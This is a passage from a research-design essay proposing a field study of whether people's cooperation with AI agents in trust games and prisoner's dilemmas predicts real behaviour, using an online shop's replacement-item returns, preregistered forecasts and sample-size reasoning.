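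Random assignment by coin toss is essential because people in recorded negotiations may concede when they already expect a deal. Concessions and deals would then occur together even if conceding achieved nothing. Beliefs in the 2021 games present the same problem, since nobody assigned them at random.

In the 2021 prisoner's dilemma, for example, a forecaster who gives every participant a 36% chance of cooperating with the AI has an average Brier score of 0.229. One who knows each person's expectation and forecasts 54% or 16% accordingly scores 0.194. The difference measures how much knowing the expectations improves the forecast, although a fair test would use new participants.

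To test whether the games predict everyday conduct, researchers would need an everyday situation that resembles the second move of the trust game. An online shop could provide one by sending a replacement for a faulty item before the customer has returned the original. The shop has then already cooperated, and the customer can post the old item back or keep both. Researchers would randomly assign each request to an employee or an AI agent and truthfully tell the customer which was handling it. The shop would bear the loss in both cases, so a difference in return rates could not be due to who loses money.

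Some weeks earlier, a sample of customers in at least two countries would play trust games and prisoner's dilemmas against people and against an AI. They would make several choices of each kind, to reduce noise, and state what they expected of each partner. They would also agree to let researchers link their answers to later shop records. Taking part might make people more scrupulous, so the researchers should also compare return rates among customers who never played.

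Everyone would register a forecast before the first replacement goes out. One forecast would follow a simple rule that fewer people return items to an AI. The others would come from the games, the return rates in the study's previous round, and a language model that had read the plan. *General Social Agents* (2025) similarly registered simulated players' choices in new three-player games before collecting any from people. Basing the simulated players on theories of behaviour cut their average error by about a fifth.

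The researchers would repeat the study with each new generation of model, keeping one old agent unchanged for part of the sample. If customers begin to treat the old agent differently too, people's attitudes have shifted. If they treat only the new agent differently, its behaviour or reputation is the likelier reason. Before each round, the researchers would also run the new agent through a set of games like Affonso's to record how readily it cooperates, forgives and retaliates. Forecasts could then be based on those properties, which a later model may share, instead of on a product name that will soon disappear.

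Two countries, two shops and two generations would give eight comparisons between AI and human staff. Random guessing would get the direction right in seven or more of them only 3.5% of the time, so seven correct could be the standard for planning by direction. Two or three clear reversals would count against it. The games themselves are worth running only if they predict the size of the gap, or which customers keep the item, better than the simple rule and last year's records do.

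Such a study would need more than 1,800 people to detect that a 13-point gap had vanished between one generation and the next. Most customers probably return what they owe, so the gaps would be smaller and need even more people to detect. A big retailer handles enough faulty goods to run the study, but it would have to keep the same model in place until each round ended, even if a better one came out.
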